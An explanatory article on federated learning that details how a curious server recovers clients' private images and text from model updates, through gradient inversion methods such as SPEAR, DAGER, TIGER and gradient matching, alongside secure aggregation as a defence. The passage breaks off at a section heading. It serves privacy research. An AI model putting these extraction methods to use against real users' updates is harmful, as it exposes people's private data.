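# How a curious server can recover users' data in federated learning, and how secret sharing hides individual updates

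## What does the server in federated learning see?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices or inside many separate institutions. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines all the clients' changes into a new version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind the photos on a phone and everything its owner types, including passwords and private messages. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it for its own keyboard and for recognising the phrase "Hey Siri". The other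 standard examples are hospitals that want a joint clinical model and banks that want a joint fraud detector.

The raw data never leaves the client. The client does compute the changes from that data, though, so they carry some information about it.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent and colleagues describe a typical round on phones, which begins when the server picks some clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current model and a training program, run the program on their own data, and send back the results. Once enough clients have reported, the server may go on without the slowest. It averages the results, uses the average to update the shared model, and starts the next round. A typical application on phones needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 phones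 in each round.

The model in nearly all of this work is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. For a phone keyboard, the input is the words typed so far and the output is a probability for every possible next word. Training means adjusting the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples, each of which pairs an input with the right answer. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model is on those examples. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Moving every parameter a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss:

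new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

For instance, suppose a model has a single parameter w and predicts w × x, and a client holds one example, with x = 2 and the right answer 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², and the gradient is 4(2w − 6). If the server sends out w = 1, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With η = 0.1, the client moves w to 2.6, and the loss falls to 0.64. Real models are updated in the same way but have many more parameters. A small network that McMahan and colleagues used to recognise handwritten digits had 199,210.

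### The update after one step and after several

A client's update, Δ, is the list of differences between its parameters after training and the parameters it received. In the example, Δ is 1.6. Some systems have clients return the new parameters instead, but the server still has the old ones and can subtract them to get Δ, as *NL-SME* (2025) notes.

After one local step, with w₀ for the parameters the server sent and g(w₀) for the gradient there,

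Δ = −η · g(w₀)

A server that knows η can divide the update by it to recover the gradient exactly (−1.6 / 0.1 = −16). Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, checked this on an image classifier in which the client trained only the last layer. The gradient they calculated from the update matched the client's own gradient, with a mean squared difference of 0.0.

Sending a message after every step, however, takes a lot of communication, which is the main bottleneck on phones. McMahan and colleagues therefore let each client take many steps before sending a message, a method they named federated averaging (FedAvg). It cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. One-step training (FedSGD) was already rare in practice when Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues published *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022). In one of the paper's test settings, a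 client splits 50 images into ten batches of five and goes through all of them ten times, so it takes 100 steps before sending anything to the server.

After k steps the update is a sum:

Δ = −η · [g₀(w₀) + g₁(w₁) + … + gₖ₋₁(wₖ₋₁)]

Each term is a gradient at different parameters, usually on a different batch of examples, so g now has a subscript too. In the toy model, a second step starts from w = 2.6, where the gradient is −3.2, and ends at 2.92, so the update is now 1.92. If the server divides the update by −η and by the two steps, it gets −9.6, which is the average of −16 and −3.2 but not a gradient the client computed.

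*A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes the parameters as moving along a path during local training, with the server seeing only the two ends. The more steps the client takes, the worse the gradient at the starting point matches the update. Dimitrov and colleagues add that the server does not know which examples went into which batch, and that the usual methods for working out the examples' labels (the right answers) rely on the parameters staying fixed. Simple division also fails if the client uses momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into later ones, or an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The update still depends on the data, however, and the server usually knows the training procedure well enough to rerun it on guessed data and compare the result with what the client sent.

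Once the updates are in, the server averages them, giving more weight to clients with more data. If client i has nᵢ examples out of N in total,

new shared parameters = old shared parameters + Σ (nᵢ / N) · Δᵢ

Say one client has 300 examples and an update of 1.6, and another has 100 examples and an update of 0.4. The weighted average is (300 × 1.6 + 100 × 0.4) / 400 = 1.3.

### The curious server

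A curious server, called "honest-but-curious" in the literature, follows the protocol exactly, sending out the proper model and averaging the updates correctly. It also keeps what it receives and tries to learn everything it can from it. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) points out that clients cannot detect this, because the messages they receive are all normal. "Server" here means anyone with full access to the machine, which Avent and colleagues take to include an intruder as well as the operator.

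An update can reveal a lot about a user's data, even though, as McMahan and colleagues argued, it can never contain more information than that data and will generally contain much less. They note in a footnote that if the model's input simply records which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, found the same weakness in common network designs for keyboards. These have at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary, and its gradient entry is non-zero only if that word was in the input.

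A curious server learns most of what it knows by doing its normal job. It knows the network's architecture, or layout, and its current parameters because it sends both to the clients. It normally also knows the learning rate because it supplies the training program. It knows how many examples each client has, which it needs to weight the updates, and it receives every individual update in each round.

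Researchers make different assumptions about what the server knows, which matters when comparing their results. *DECIFR* (2026) assumes a server that does not know the clients' learning rate. Carletti and colleagues instead give the server extra information, namely the batch size, the number of local steps, the type and resolution of the data, and a public dataset that resembles the client's. The dataset is the most generous assumption because the server does not get it from the protocol and has to find it elsewhere. This is easy for faces and presumably much harder for an unusual kind of medical scan.

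Papers also differ slightly on which servers count as honest-but-curious. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) excludes any server that modifies the model. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) includes a server that chooses, before training starts, an architecture that makes images easier to recover, because the server doesn't interfere with the clients' local training. A client would have trouble telling whether the server chose the architecture for that purpose or for ordinary engineering reasons.

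Three other adversaries are easy to confuse with the curious server.

An eavesdropper reads the traffic between client and server without altering it, for instance from a compromised router or at an internet provider. *MedHE* (2025) considers both cases for medical data. Encrypting the connection protects the traffic from an eavesdropper but not from the server, which decrypts what it receives.

Colluding clients share what they know with the server. Each client knows its own data and sees the shared model in the rounds it joins. In plain federated learning, the server gains little from this because it already has every client's update. Collusion becomes important when a protocol hides individual updates, because the server can then subtract the colluding clients' updates from the total to narrow down the other clients' updates.

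A malicious server, also called an active one, breaks the protocol, for example by sending out a doctored model or lying about which clients have disconnected. It can extract more than a curious server, which follows the protocol, but clients who inspect the model or its gradients can sometimes notice the manipulation.

### Phones and institutions

How serious each of these threats is, and what a defence can afford, depends on who the clients are. Avent and colleagues separate two settings, with these typical characteristics as of 2019:

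| | Phones and other devices | Hospitals, banks and other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Availability | a fraction at any one time, often varying with the time of day | almost always |
| Participation | probably one round per training task | possibly every round |
| Reliability | 5% or more of a round's clients fail or disconnect | relatively high |
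| Main bottleneck | usually communication | computation or communication |

A curious server may get only one update from a phone but hundreds from the same hospital, all computed from largely the same records.

Bonawitz and colleagues explain that phones generally cannot open direct connections to one another and have no built-in way to check that a message really comes from another phone. Any message between phones therefore has to pass through the server, the party from which information needs to be hidden. Disconnections, or dropouts, are harmless if the server simply averages whatever arrives, but they cause problems when a protocol makes one client's message depend on another's.

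### Arithmetic modulo a number

Most cryptographic methods work on whole numbers in a fixed range, so in protocols that hide updates, a client first scales each entry of its update and rounds it to an integer. All further calculation is modulo R, meaning that whenever a result falls outside the range 0 to R − 1, the protocol adds or subtracts R until the result is back inside, much as a clock goes from 12 to 1.

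If the modulus R is 100, the numbers from 50 to 99 can stand for −50 to −1. Three clients hold the values 20, 35 and −15, and the third writes its value as 85. The total is 140, which is 40 modulo 100, the correct sum. This works only if the true sum is within the range that R can represent, here −50 to 49, so R has to grow with the number of clients. With 1,024 clients and values between 0 and 65,535, the rule from Bonawitz and colleagues sets R to 67,107,841, so each entry takes 26 bits instead of 16.

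The benefit appears when a client adds a random number to its value. Suppose the client with 20 draws a number between 0 and 99, gets 98, and adds it in the ordinary way. Anyone who sees the result, 118, knows that the original value was at least 19. Modulo 100 the result is 18, and 18 is exactly as likely for every possible original value, so it reveals nothing. (Secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces, also needs division, and for that reason uses a prime number as R.)

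### What the server needs

In FedAvg, the server receives every client's update separately and can analyse each one, as NIST, the US standards agency, observes. Bonawitz and colleagues, whose 2017 protocol was built for phones, point out that the server can compute the average from just two totals, the sum of the weighted updates and the total number of examples. In the example above, the first client would multiply its update of 1.6 by its 300 examples and contribute 480 and 300. The second would multiply its update of 0.4 by its 100 examples and contribute 40 and 100. The server would then divide the totals, 520 by 400, and get the same average of 1.3 without seeing either client's update.

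## How can an update be solved for the data behind it?

For some models, a curious server can calculate the data behind a client's update exactly, in the simplest case with a single division. Recovering training data from a gradient or update is called gradient inversion.

### Recovering one input

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units called neurons. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all of the layer's inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more number, its bias:

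z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The weights and biases are parameters, so the gradient has an entry for each of them. Let δ, the error signal, be the rate at which the loss would rise if z went up slightly. Raising the bias a little raises z by the same amount, so the gradient entry for the bias is δ. Raising w₁ a little raises z by x₁ times as much, so the entry for w₁ is δ · x₁. For the whole neuron,

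weight gradient = δ · (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

bias gradient = δ

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore returns the input. For example, if the input is (3, 1, 4) and the error signal is 0.5, the weight gradient is (1.5, 0.5, 2) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives (3, 1, 4). If the input is a photo, these numbers are its pixel values, so the server gets an exact copy.

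In 2017, Phong, Aono and colleagues published a method for recovering an input exactly when the update is computed from that input alone. *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the derivation showing that the server needs only one neuron whose bias gradient is not zero. The server does not need to know the learning rate η, because η scales the weight and bias parts of the update equally and cancels when one is divided by the other.

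Taking more local steps does not protect a client that trains on a single example, at least if the layer is the first in the network. Each step adds another multiple of the same input to the update. If the error signal is 0.5 in one step and 0.2 in the next, the server divides 0.7 × (3, 1, 4) by 0.7 and still recovers (3, 1, 4).

The division recovers only the input to the fully connected layer, a limit that Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss in *ARES*. Many image models start with convolutional layers, which scan a picture for small local patterns, and have fully connected layers only later. In such a model, the server recovers an intermediate description of the picture and still has to reconstruct the pixels from it.

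### Why two inputs get mixed up

Clients usually compute a gradient on a batch of examples. Call the input above A, and add an input B = (1, 0, 2) with an error signal of 0.3. On its own, B would produce a weight gradient of (0.3, 0, 0.6) and a bias gradient of 0.3. The client's gradient combines the two:

weight gradient = (1.5, 0.5, 2) + (0.3, 0, 0.6) = (1.8, 0.5, 2.6)

bias gradient = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8

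(Strictly, the client averages over the batch, but halving both lines does not change their ratio.) The division now gives (2.25, 0.625, 3.25), a weighted average of A and B in the ratio 5 to 3. The result can be even less like the data because error signals can have opposite signs, as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) note in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*. If B's error signal were −0.3, the division would give (6, 2.5, 7), which is outside the range between A and B.

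But a real layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and each one mixes the same inputs in different proportions. The exact methods for batches use these mixtures to recover the individual inputs.

### Labels and words

Some information leaks without any such separation. A model that sorts inputs into classes has one neuron per class in its last layer and turns their outputs into probabilities. With the usual loss function, the error signal for each class is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is the right one. Suppose the model gives a photo of a horse the probabilities 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for horse. The error signals, and so the bias gradients, are 0.2, 0.7 and −0.9. Only the entry for horse is negative, which reveals the label. In 2020, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen used these signs to read off the label of a single example in a method called iDLG.

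For a batch, each entry is the average probability the model predicts for a class minus the share of examples in that class. A new model with ten classes typically gives each a probability of roughly 0.1, so if the entry for horses is −0.2, about 30% of the batch must be horses. The server learns how many examples have each label but not which ones. A keyboard model predicts the next word, so its labels are words that the user typed.

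Words also leak at the input end. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and store a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in their vocabulary. The input adds a gradient only to the rows for tokens in the client's text, as in the keyboard models that Bonawitz and colleagues examined.

These rows stand out more clearly in some models than in others. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) looked for non-zero rows in gradients from Pythia-160M, a small language model. This recovered 866 of the 921 tokens in the training text and selected no wrong ones. GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, uses the same table to read tokens and to score possible next tokens, and the scoring gives nearly every row some gradient. With GPT-2, the search found 875 of 906 tokens, but about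 four in five of the tokens it selected were wrong. Even a perfect list of tokens doesn't give the order of the words, but a name or a diagnosis can be sensitive without it.

### Separating a batch of images

For a whole layer, the weight gradient is a table G with one row per neuron. It is the product of two tables that the server cannot see:

G = D · X

X has one row per example, containing the input. D has one row per neuron and one column per example, containing the error signals.

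Take a layer of 200 neurons and a batch of 20 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photos with 3,072 values each. G has 200 rows, but every row is a mixture of the same 20 images, so only 20 of the rows can be independent of one another. This number is the rank of G, and it tells the server the batch size. A standard matrix calculation then splits G into two tables L and R of the same shapes as D and X. The rows of R are still mixtures of the images, but only one step separates them from the real ones. There is a single 20 × 20 table Q for which

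D = L · Q and X = Q⁻¹ · R

The server therefore has to find the 400 numbers in Q instead of 61,440 pixel values.

It can recognise the right Q because of the activation function, which each neuron applies to z to produce its output. The common choice, ReLU, outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a neuron outputs zero for some example, a slight change in z doesn't affect the loss, so the error signal is exactly zero. In a newly initialised network, about half of the entries in D are zero for this reason. Multiplying L by a correct column of Q therefore gives a column of D that is about half zeros, while a wrong column gives a blend of several columns of D, with far fewer zeros.

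*SPEAR* (2024) was the first method to recover whole batches exactly without tampering with the model, and it finds the columns by guessing. The server picks 19 of the 200 neurons at random and calculates the column that would make all 19 of their entries zero. If those neurons were all inactive for the same image, the column is correct, and roughly half of its other 181 entries are also zero. The server discards any column without these extra zeros. Each guess has about a 1 in 524,000 chance of finding the column for a particular image, and about a 1 in 26,000 chance of finding one for any of the 20. Once the server has all 20 columns, it uses the bias gradient to fix their scale and calculates the images, though not their order. It can check the result without seeing the real data, because each recovered image must activate exactly the neurons with nonzero entries in its column of D.

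The method assumes a fully connected layer with ReLU, a batch smaller than both the number of neurons and the number of input values, and examples that are not mixtures of one another. It needs no labels and no knowledge of what the data looks like. In tests with 200 neurons per layer, *SPEAR* recovered 99% of batches of 20, taking one to three minutes per batch on a graphics processor. This held for images ranging from handwritten digits to photos of 720 × 720 pixels. On VGG16, a convolutional network, *SPEAR* recovered the inputs to the first fully connected layer almost perfectly, but the pictures only approximately.

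The attack's weakness is that each additional image roughly doubles the number of guesses. With a limit of two billion guesses, the success rate fell to 63% for batches of 24 images. When the attack started from an approximate reconstruction, which the next section covers, it recovered six out of ten batches of 100 images in a wider network.

*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the guessing with a search. It borrows from dictionary learning, a field that looks for ways to write data as combinations of a few basic elements. The server starts with a random column q of fixed length and adjusts it step by step to reduce the sum of the absolute values in L · q. This sum tends to be small when many entries are zero, so the search often ends at a correct column. The server repeats this from a million random starting points, with 500 steps for each. The computing time now grows polynomially with the batch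 size (as a power of it) instead of exponentially. On CIFAR-10, the method recovered these shares of batches almost perfectly:

| Neurons per layer | Smallest batch tested | Middle batch | Largest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% of batches of 20 | 77% of batches of 25 | 25% of batches of 30 |
| 1,000 | 100% of batches of 65 | 41% of batches of 100 | 0% of batches of 150 |
| 4,000 | 100% of batches of 100 | 100% of batches of 150 | 7% of batches of 210 |

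A different search procedure raised the last figure to 77%. Wider layers leak more because the batch size beyond which recovery fails grows with the layer's width, though slightly more slowly.

Several local steps do not necessarily stop the attack. The first layer's inputs stay the same while its parameters change, so the total update is still a mixture of the same images. However, an entry of D is now zero only if the neuron was inactive for that image at every step. With 4,000 neurons, *SPEAR++* recovered 92% of batches of 150 after clients had taken 75 local steps (15 passes over their data in mini-batches of 30). A batch counted as recovered even if the average quality of its reconstructed images was well short of pixel-perfect. By the same standard, the method recovered 75% of batches of 20 after the researchers added random noise about as large as a typical gradient entry.

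#### Lattices

Li and colleagues treat the same equation, G = D · X, as a hidden subset sum problem from cryptography, where the goal is to find the original numbers from sums of some of them, without knowing which numbers went into each sum. They assume every non-zero error signal equals 1, so each neuron's gradient is the sum of the inputs that activate it. A neuron that responds to both A and B from the example would give (4, 1, 6), and one that responds only to A would give (3, 1, 4).

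Cryptographers solve this problem with lattices. A lattice is the set of points you can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of given vectors, like a regular grid in many dimensions. The server scales the gradient to whole numbers and looks for short whole-number vectors at right angles to the observed sums. If these vectors are short enough, they are very likely also at right angles to the hidden columns of D. The server uses them to find a small lattice that contains those columns, and it can recognise the columns because they consist only of zeros and ones. Once it knows D, it can find X with ordinary algebra.

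In tests, the attack recovered 500 examples without error, in batches of 10, from CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and a dataset of shopping histories. It also perfectly recovered a batch of 40 cat photos, although many earlier attacks had trouble with examples that share a label. The computation required grows with about the ninth power of the batch size, so doubling the batch multiplies it by about 512.

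Li and colleagues seem to go too far in presenting this growth as an explanation of why large batches resist gradient inversion. Going from a batch of 10 to one of 150 would multiply the work by about 38 billion, yet *SPEAR++* recovered batches of 150. The ninth power applies to one family of algorithms, and other methods can require much less computation. The assumption about error signals is also unrealistic, since in a real network they vary from neuron to neuron and from example to example. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their method to take considerably longer on the general problem.

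#### Recovering one image and subtracting it

A more recent attack, published by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi in September 2026, goes back to simple division. Suppose the neuron with the mixed gradient of (1.8, 0.5, 2.6) and 0.8 has a neighbour that only B activates. Dividing the neighbour's gradients gives B exactly. The server has the model, so it can run B through it and calculate B's contribution to the mixed gradient, which is (0.3, 0, 0.6) and 0.3. Subtracting this leaves (1.5, 0.5, 2) and 0.5, and another division gives A. In a large batch, removing each recovered image can leave other neurons with only one image, so the server repeats the process until no such neuron is left.

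The server doesn't know in advance which neurons respond to a single image, and subtracting a mixture by mistake would spoil every later step. So it tests each candidate by calculating the bias gradient the candidate would have caused under every possible label. If the candidate is a real image, the gradient for its true label matches the observed one, which also reveals the label. A mixture almost never matches under any label.

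With 1,000 neurons, an unmodified model and batches of 128, this method recovered every image from CIFAR-100 and 95% of those from ImageNet, two standard photo collections. It recovered 67% of images from CIFAR-10 but only 2% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. With batches of 256, the rate was below 27% on all eight datasets. *SPEAR++* recovered 41% of CIFAR-10 batches of 100 with the same number of neurons, but that figure counts complete batches rather than single images.

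The attack recovers unusual images first, because they activate neurons that few others do. In one batch of 256, it recovered 61 images over five rounds before it stalled, and most of them were atypical. An average success rate can therefore understate the risk to people with unusual data. The tests covered only freshly initialised networks and a single local step, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave the extension to federated averaging to future work.

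All of these methods apply most directly to networks that start with a fully connected layer and use ReLU. Such networks are common for tabular data but rare for photos.

### Testing words against the gradient

Exact recovery is easier for text because every token comes from a vocabulary that the server knows, so the server can test candidates one by one instead of separating the mixtures. *DAGER* (2024) uses this against transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer first turns each token into its embedding. Its first attention layer, which relates the tokens to one another, then multiplies the embeddings by tables of weights. As with images, the gradient of such a table consists of mixtures of the table's inputs, here the embeddings of the client's tokens.

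The example from before shows how the test works. Let A = (3, 1, 4) and B = (1, 0, 2) now be the embeddings of two tokens in the client's text. The server sees only mixtures of them, such as (1.8, 0.5, 2.6) and (1.2, 0.5, 1.4). All possible mixtures of A and B form a plane, which is their span. Two different mixtures are enough to work out its equation, which is

2x − 2y − z = 0

The server can now check the embedding of each token in the vocabulary against the equation. A satisfies it (6 − 2 − 4 = 0), and so does B. A token with the embedding (2, 1, 1) gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so it was not in the text. A token that was not in the text would pass only if its embedding lay exactly in the plane, which is extremely unlikely in a real model, where embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

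GPT-2's embeddings also depend on a token's position, so this test shows roughly which tokens could be at each position. To reconstruct the sentences, the server runs a similar test on the second attention layer, whose inputs also depend on the preceding words. It starts with the possible first tokens, extends each by one token, keeps the beginnings that pass, and repeats. In one batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the test on the first layer cut the roughly 50,000 possible starting tokens to fewer than 300, and the test on the second layer left only the 32 correct ones.

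This works efficiently for models like GPT-2 that process text from left to right. In models like BERT, where every position also depends on the words after it, the server has to test whole sentences, and there are quickly too many combinations to try. *DAGER* recovered single sentences from BERT perfectly, but it recovered only 37% of the tokens in batches of eight film reviews.

The method assumes that the server knows the vocabulary, that the error signals vary enough for the mixtures to cover the whole span, and that the text has fewer tokens than the embeddings have dimensions. The server does not need the labels, the sentence lengths or the gradient of the embedding table. On GPT-2, the method took 3.5 hours for 100 batches of eight film reviews, or about two minutes per batch. On the larger LLaMa-2, it took more than two hours for one batch of 128 sentences.

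Several local steps make little difference here, because the embeddings that enter the first attention layer hardly change. After 40 steps on 16 reviews, *DAGER* still recovered 95% of the tokens. Raising the learning rate fivefold reduced this to 84%, because large changes to the earlier parameters shift the inputs to the second layer.

### The rank limit

A model's hidden dimension is the number of dimensions in its embeddings. It is 3 in the example, 768 in the standard GPT-2 and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa-2. Suppose the client's text also contains a third token with the embedding (0, 1, 0), which is not in the plane of A and B. Mixtures of the three embeddings then cover all of three-dimensional space, so there is no equation left to check and every token in the vocabulary passes. The same happens in GPT-2 once the batch contains 768 tokens with independent embeddings.

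The test becomes less reliable even before that. If the hidden dimension is d and the tokens span b dimensions, on average (d − b)/d of a random embedding's squared length lies outside the span. In GPT-2, that is about half with 391 tokens and about 1% with 760. At 760 tokens, the server can no longer easily tell the small distance from zero, because computers round numbers.

The results for film reviews show the limit clearly. These are the shares of tokens that *DAGER* recovered:

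| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 (768 dimensions) | LLaMa-2 7B (4,096 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 98% | 100% |
| 64 | 3% | 98% |
| 128 | 0% | 99.7% |

Recovery depends on the total number of tokens, so it works on larger batches when the sentences are shorter. With the short example sentences of a grammar dataset, the server recovered all the text from GPT-2's gradient at 64 sentences and 30% of the tokens at 128. In the larger batch, it could recover tokens only by ignoring the weakest directions in the gradient, so that the remaining directions did not span the whole space. Larger models generally have larger hidden dimensions, so they leak more text per update.

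The limit applies to this test, not to gradient inversion in general. In November 2026 Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80% of sentences exactly from the summed gradients of several clients, with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. They subtract each sentence once they find it, which makes the rest easier to find. Their method works fully only on models that run the two main parts of each transformer block side by side, such as Pythia and GPT-J. When they tried *DAGER* on those models, it did not recover a single complete sentence, even below the limit. *DAGER*'s near-perfect scores on GPT-2 and LLaMa-2 may therefore not carry over to every language model.

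## How does a server recover data when no exact solution exists?

The exact methods fail when a batch is too large, when the network starts with convolutional layers, or when noise or rounding has made the update inexact. A curious server can then try gradient matching. It guesses the client's data, calculates the gradient that guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until this gradient resembles the real one. The result is usually only an approximate copy, but the method works with almost any model because the server only has to run the model and calculate gradients.

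### Guessing and adjusting

The server starts with a random input x′ and a label y′, which it either guesses too or reads off the gradient beforehand. Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, describe the general procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient g′ that the current guess would produce.
2. Measure the distance between g′ and the client's real gradient g.
3. Work out how this distance would change if each number in the guess went up slightly.
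4. Move each number a little in the direction that reduces the distance, and go back to step 1.

This is the same procedure as training, except that the server adjusts the input and leaves the model's parameters alone.

In the earlier model, which predicts w × x, the server sent out w = 1 and received a gradient of −16. If it also knows that the label is 6, it can guess an input x′ and calculate the gradient that guess would produce, 2x′(x′ − 6). A first guess of 1 gives −10, which is 6 away from the real gradient. Raising the guess to 1.5 gives −13.5, and raising it to 2, the client's actual input, gives exactly −16.

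But if the server had started from 5, it would have moved down to 4, which also gives a gradient of −16. Without the label, there are even more false solutions, such as an input of 1 with a label of 9. Additional parameters help rule these out. If the model also had a bias, the bias gradient would be −8 for an input of 2 and −4 for an input of 4, so the server could tell them apart. Real models have far more parameters, but different inputs can still produce almost the same gradient, so the server usually runs the attack from several starting points.

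With a batch, the server guesses all the examples at once and compares their average gradient with the one it received. It has to find more numbers from the same number of gradient entries.

#### Two ways to measure the distance

The simplest measure is the squared distance, which adds up the squared differences over all the entries:

D = Σ (g′ⱼ − gⱼ)²

The other common measure is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two gradients:

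D = 1 − (g′ · g) / (|g′| |g|)

Here g′ · g is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |g| is the length of the gradient. The cosine distance is 0 if the gradients point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, if the real gradient is (3, 4) and the guess gives (6, 8), the squared distance is 25 but the cosine distance is 0. A server that uses the cosine distance therefore doesn't need to know the learning rate, which changes the length of an update but not its direction.

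#### Image priors

Many noisy, meaningless images can produce nearly the right gradient. The server steers the search towards realistic images by adding a second term, called a prior, to the distance. The prior penalises unlikely images.

The most common prior is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 5, 5, 6, 6 has a total variation of 1, while 5, 9, 2, 6 has 15. Photos are mostly smooth, so a guess with low total variation is more plausible.

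A stronger prior is an image generator, a network trained on public images to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The server searches for the best list instead of searching over the pixels directly. *GIAS*, a method from 2021, first finds this list and then adjusts the generator to bring out details it would otherwise miss. Using a generator only works well if the public images resemble the client's. The generator can also fill gaps with plausible details that weren't in the client's photo.

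### Early attacks on images

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient matching in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* in 2019. They used the squared distance and searched for inputs and labels together. In 2020, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues switched to the cosine distance and added total variation. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2026), Guo, Huang and colleagues say the switch to cosine distance dramatically improved recovery, even on the detailed photos in ImageNet.

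Researchers commonly judge such reconstructions with two scores. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures pixel error in decibels. At 20 dB the typical error is 10% of the range from black to white, and at 40 dB it is 1%. A plain grey rectangle scores roughly 12 dB against a typical photo. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns and is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones.

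Guo and colleagues ran the 2020 attack on 50 images from each of two datasets, with a curious server, small convolutional networks and a batch size of one. Reconstructions of handwritten characters averaged 32.6 dB and an SSIM of 0.89, which is close to a perfect copy. Reconstructions of CIFAR-10 photos averaged 16.2 dB and an SSIM of 0.64.

### Recovering text: *TIGER*

Text is harder to recover by gradual adjustment because tokens are discrete. The server can adjust an embedding, but the result may not match any token. *DAGER* avoids this problem by testing only real tokens. It accepts a token if its distance from the span of the client's embeddings is below a fixed cut-off. Noise or rounding shifts the measured span slightly, and then even the correct tokens fail the test.

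*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The server calculates the span as in *DAGER*, but then starts with a random embedding and moves it step by step closer to the span, instead of accepting or rejecting tokens.

In the earlier example, the span was the plane 2x − 2y − z = 0. A point's distance from this plane is |2x − 2y − z| / 3, so a guess of (2, 1, 1) is 1/3 away, and the server can reduce this distance by adjusting the three numbers. However, every point on the plane has a distance of zero, including many that are not tokens. *TIGER* therefore runs the guess through the first 15 layers of the model and adds up its squared distance from the span at each layer. A wrong guess that lies in one span is unlikely to lie in all of them. The method also scales every vector to length 1 before measuring, because otherwise the server could reduce the distance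 by shrinking the guess to zero. Finally, it replaces each embedding with the most similar one in the vocabulary.

The search can get stuck, so the server runs it from 500 starting points with 3,000 steps each and keeps the best result. It draws the starting points from the typical embeddings at each position in public text. The choice of text hardly matters; film reviews worked about as well as Wikipedia.

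In models that read from left to right, the server recovers one token after another. In encoder models like BERT, it has to adjust all the tokens together, and it then tends to find the same sentence several times. To prevent this, *TIGER* also penalises the reverse distance. Every direction in the span must then be close to some combination of the guesses, so the guesses have to cover the entire batch. Without this term, none of ten attacks on batches of four found four different sentences.

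Kalikman and colleagues tested the attack on two Google models: Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 4-billion-parameter model that processes text from left to right, and EmbeddingGemma-300M, an encoder. The clients' data were Wikipedia passages cut to 16 tokens. ROUGE-1 measures how many tokens the original and the reconstruction share, and ROUGE-L also accounts for their order.

| Passages in the batch | Gemma-3-4B-IT, ROUGE-1 | EmbeddingGemma-300M, ROUGE-1 | EmbeddingGemma-300M, ROUGE-L |
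|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 91% | 87% |
| 2 | 99% | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 99% | 81% | 67% |
| 8 | 92% | 71% | 57% |
| 16 | not tested | 60% | 51% |

*DAGER* scored between 86% and 94% on Gemma, so *TIGER*'s advantage there is small. *TIGER* improves more on encoders such as EmbeddingGemma, where *DAGER* can find the input's tokens but not their order. Even two passages of 16 tokens have about 10³⁵ possible arrangements. *LAMP*, an older method that matches the full gradient and uses a language model as its prior, scored between 10% and 23% on the same batches.

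Longer passages make word order harder to recover. With a single passage of 256 tokens, *TIGER* still reached a ROUGE-1 of 65% on the encoder, but its ROUGE-L fell to 27%. The server would recover many of the words but have difficulty reconstructing the sentences.

Rounding matters in practice because developers often train large models with 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits. With gradients in one such format, BF16, *TIGER*'s score for batches of four on Gemma fell only from 99% to 95%, while *DAGER*'s fell to zero. These gradients therefore still contained enough information for recovery, and *DAGER* failed because of its fixed cut-off.

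The method needs the gradients of all the attention layers it uses and assumes the server knows the number of passages and their lengths. It doesn't need the labels, which for a language model would already reveal the text. *TIGER* has the same rank limit as *DAGER*.

*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) also describes an attack in which a curious server combines constraints from several layers, but the attack is not limited to text. The paper notes that most gradient matching attacks do not use the linear structure that the exact methods exploit.

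### Updates from low-rank fine-tuning

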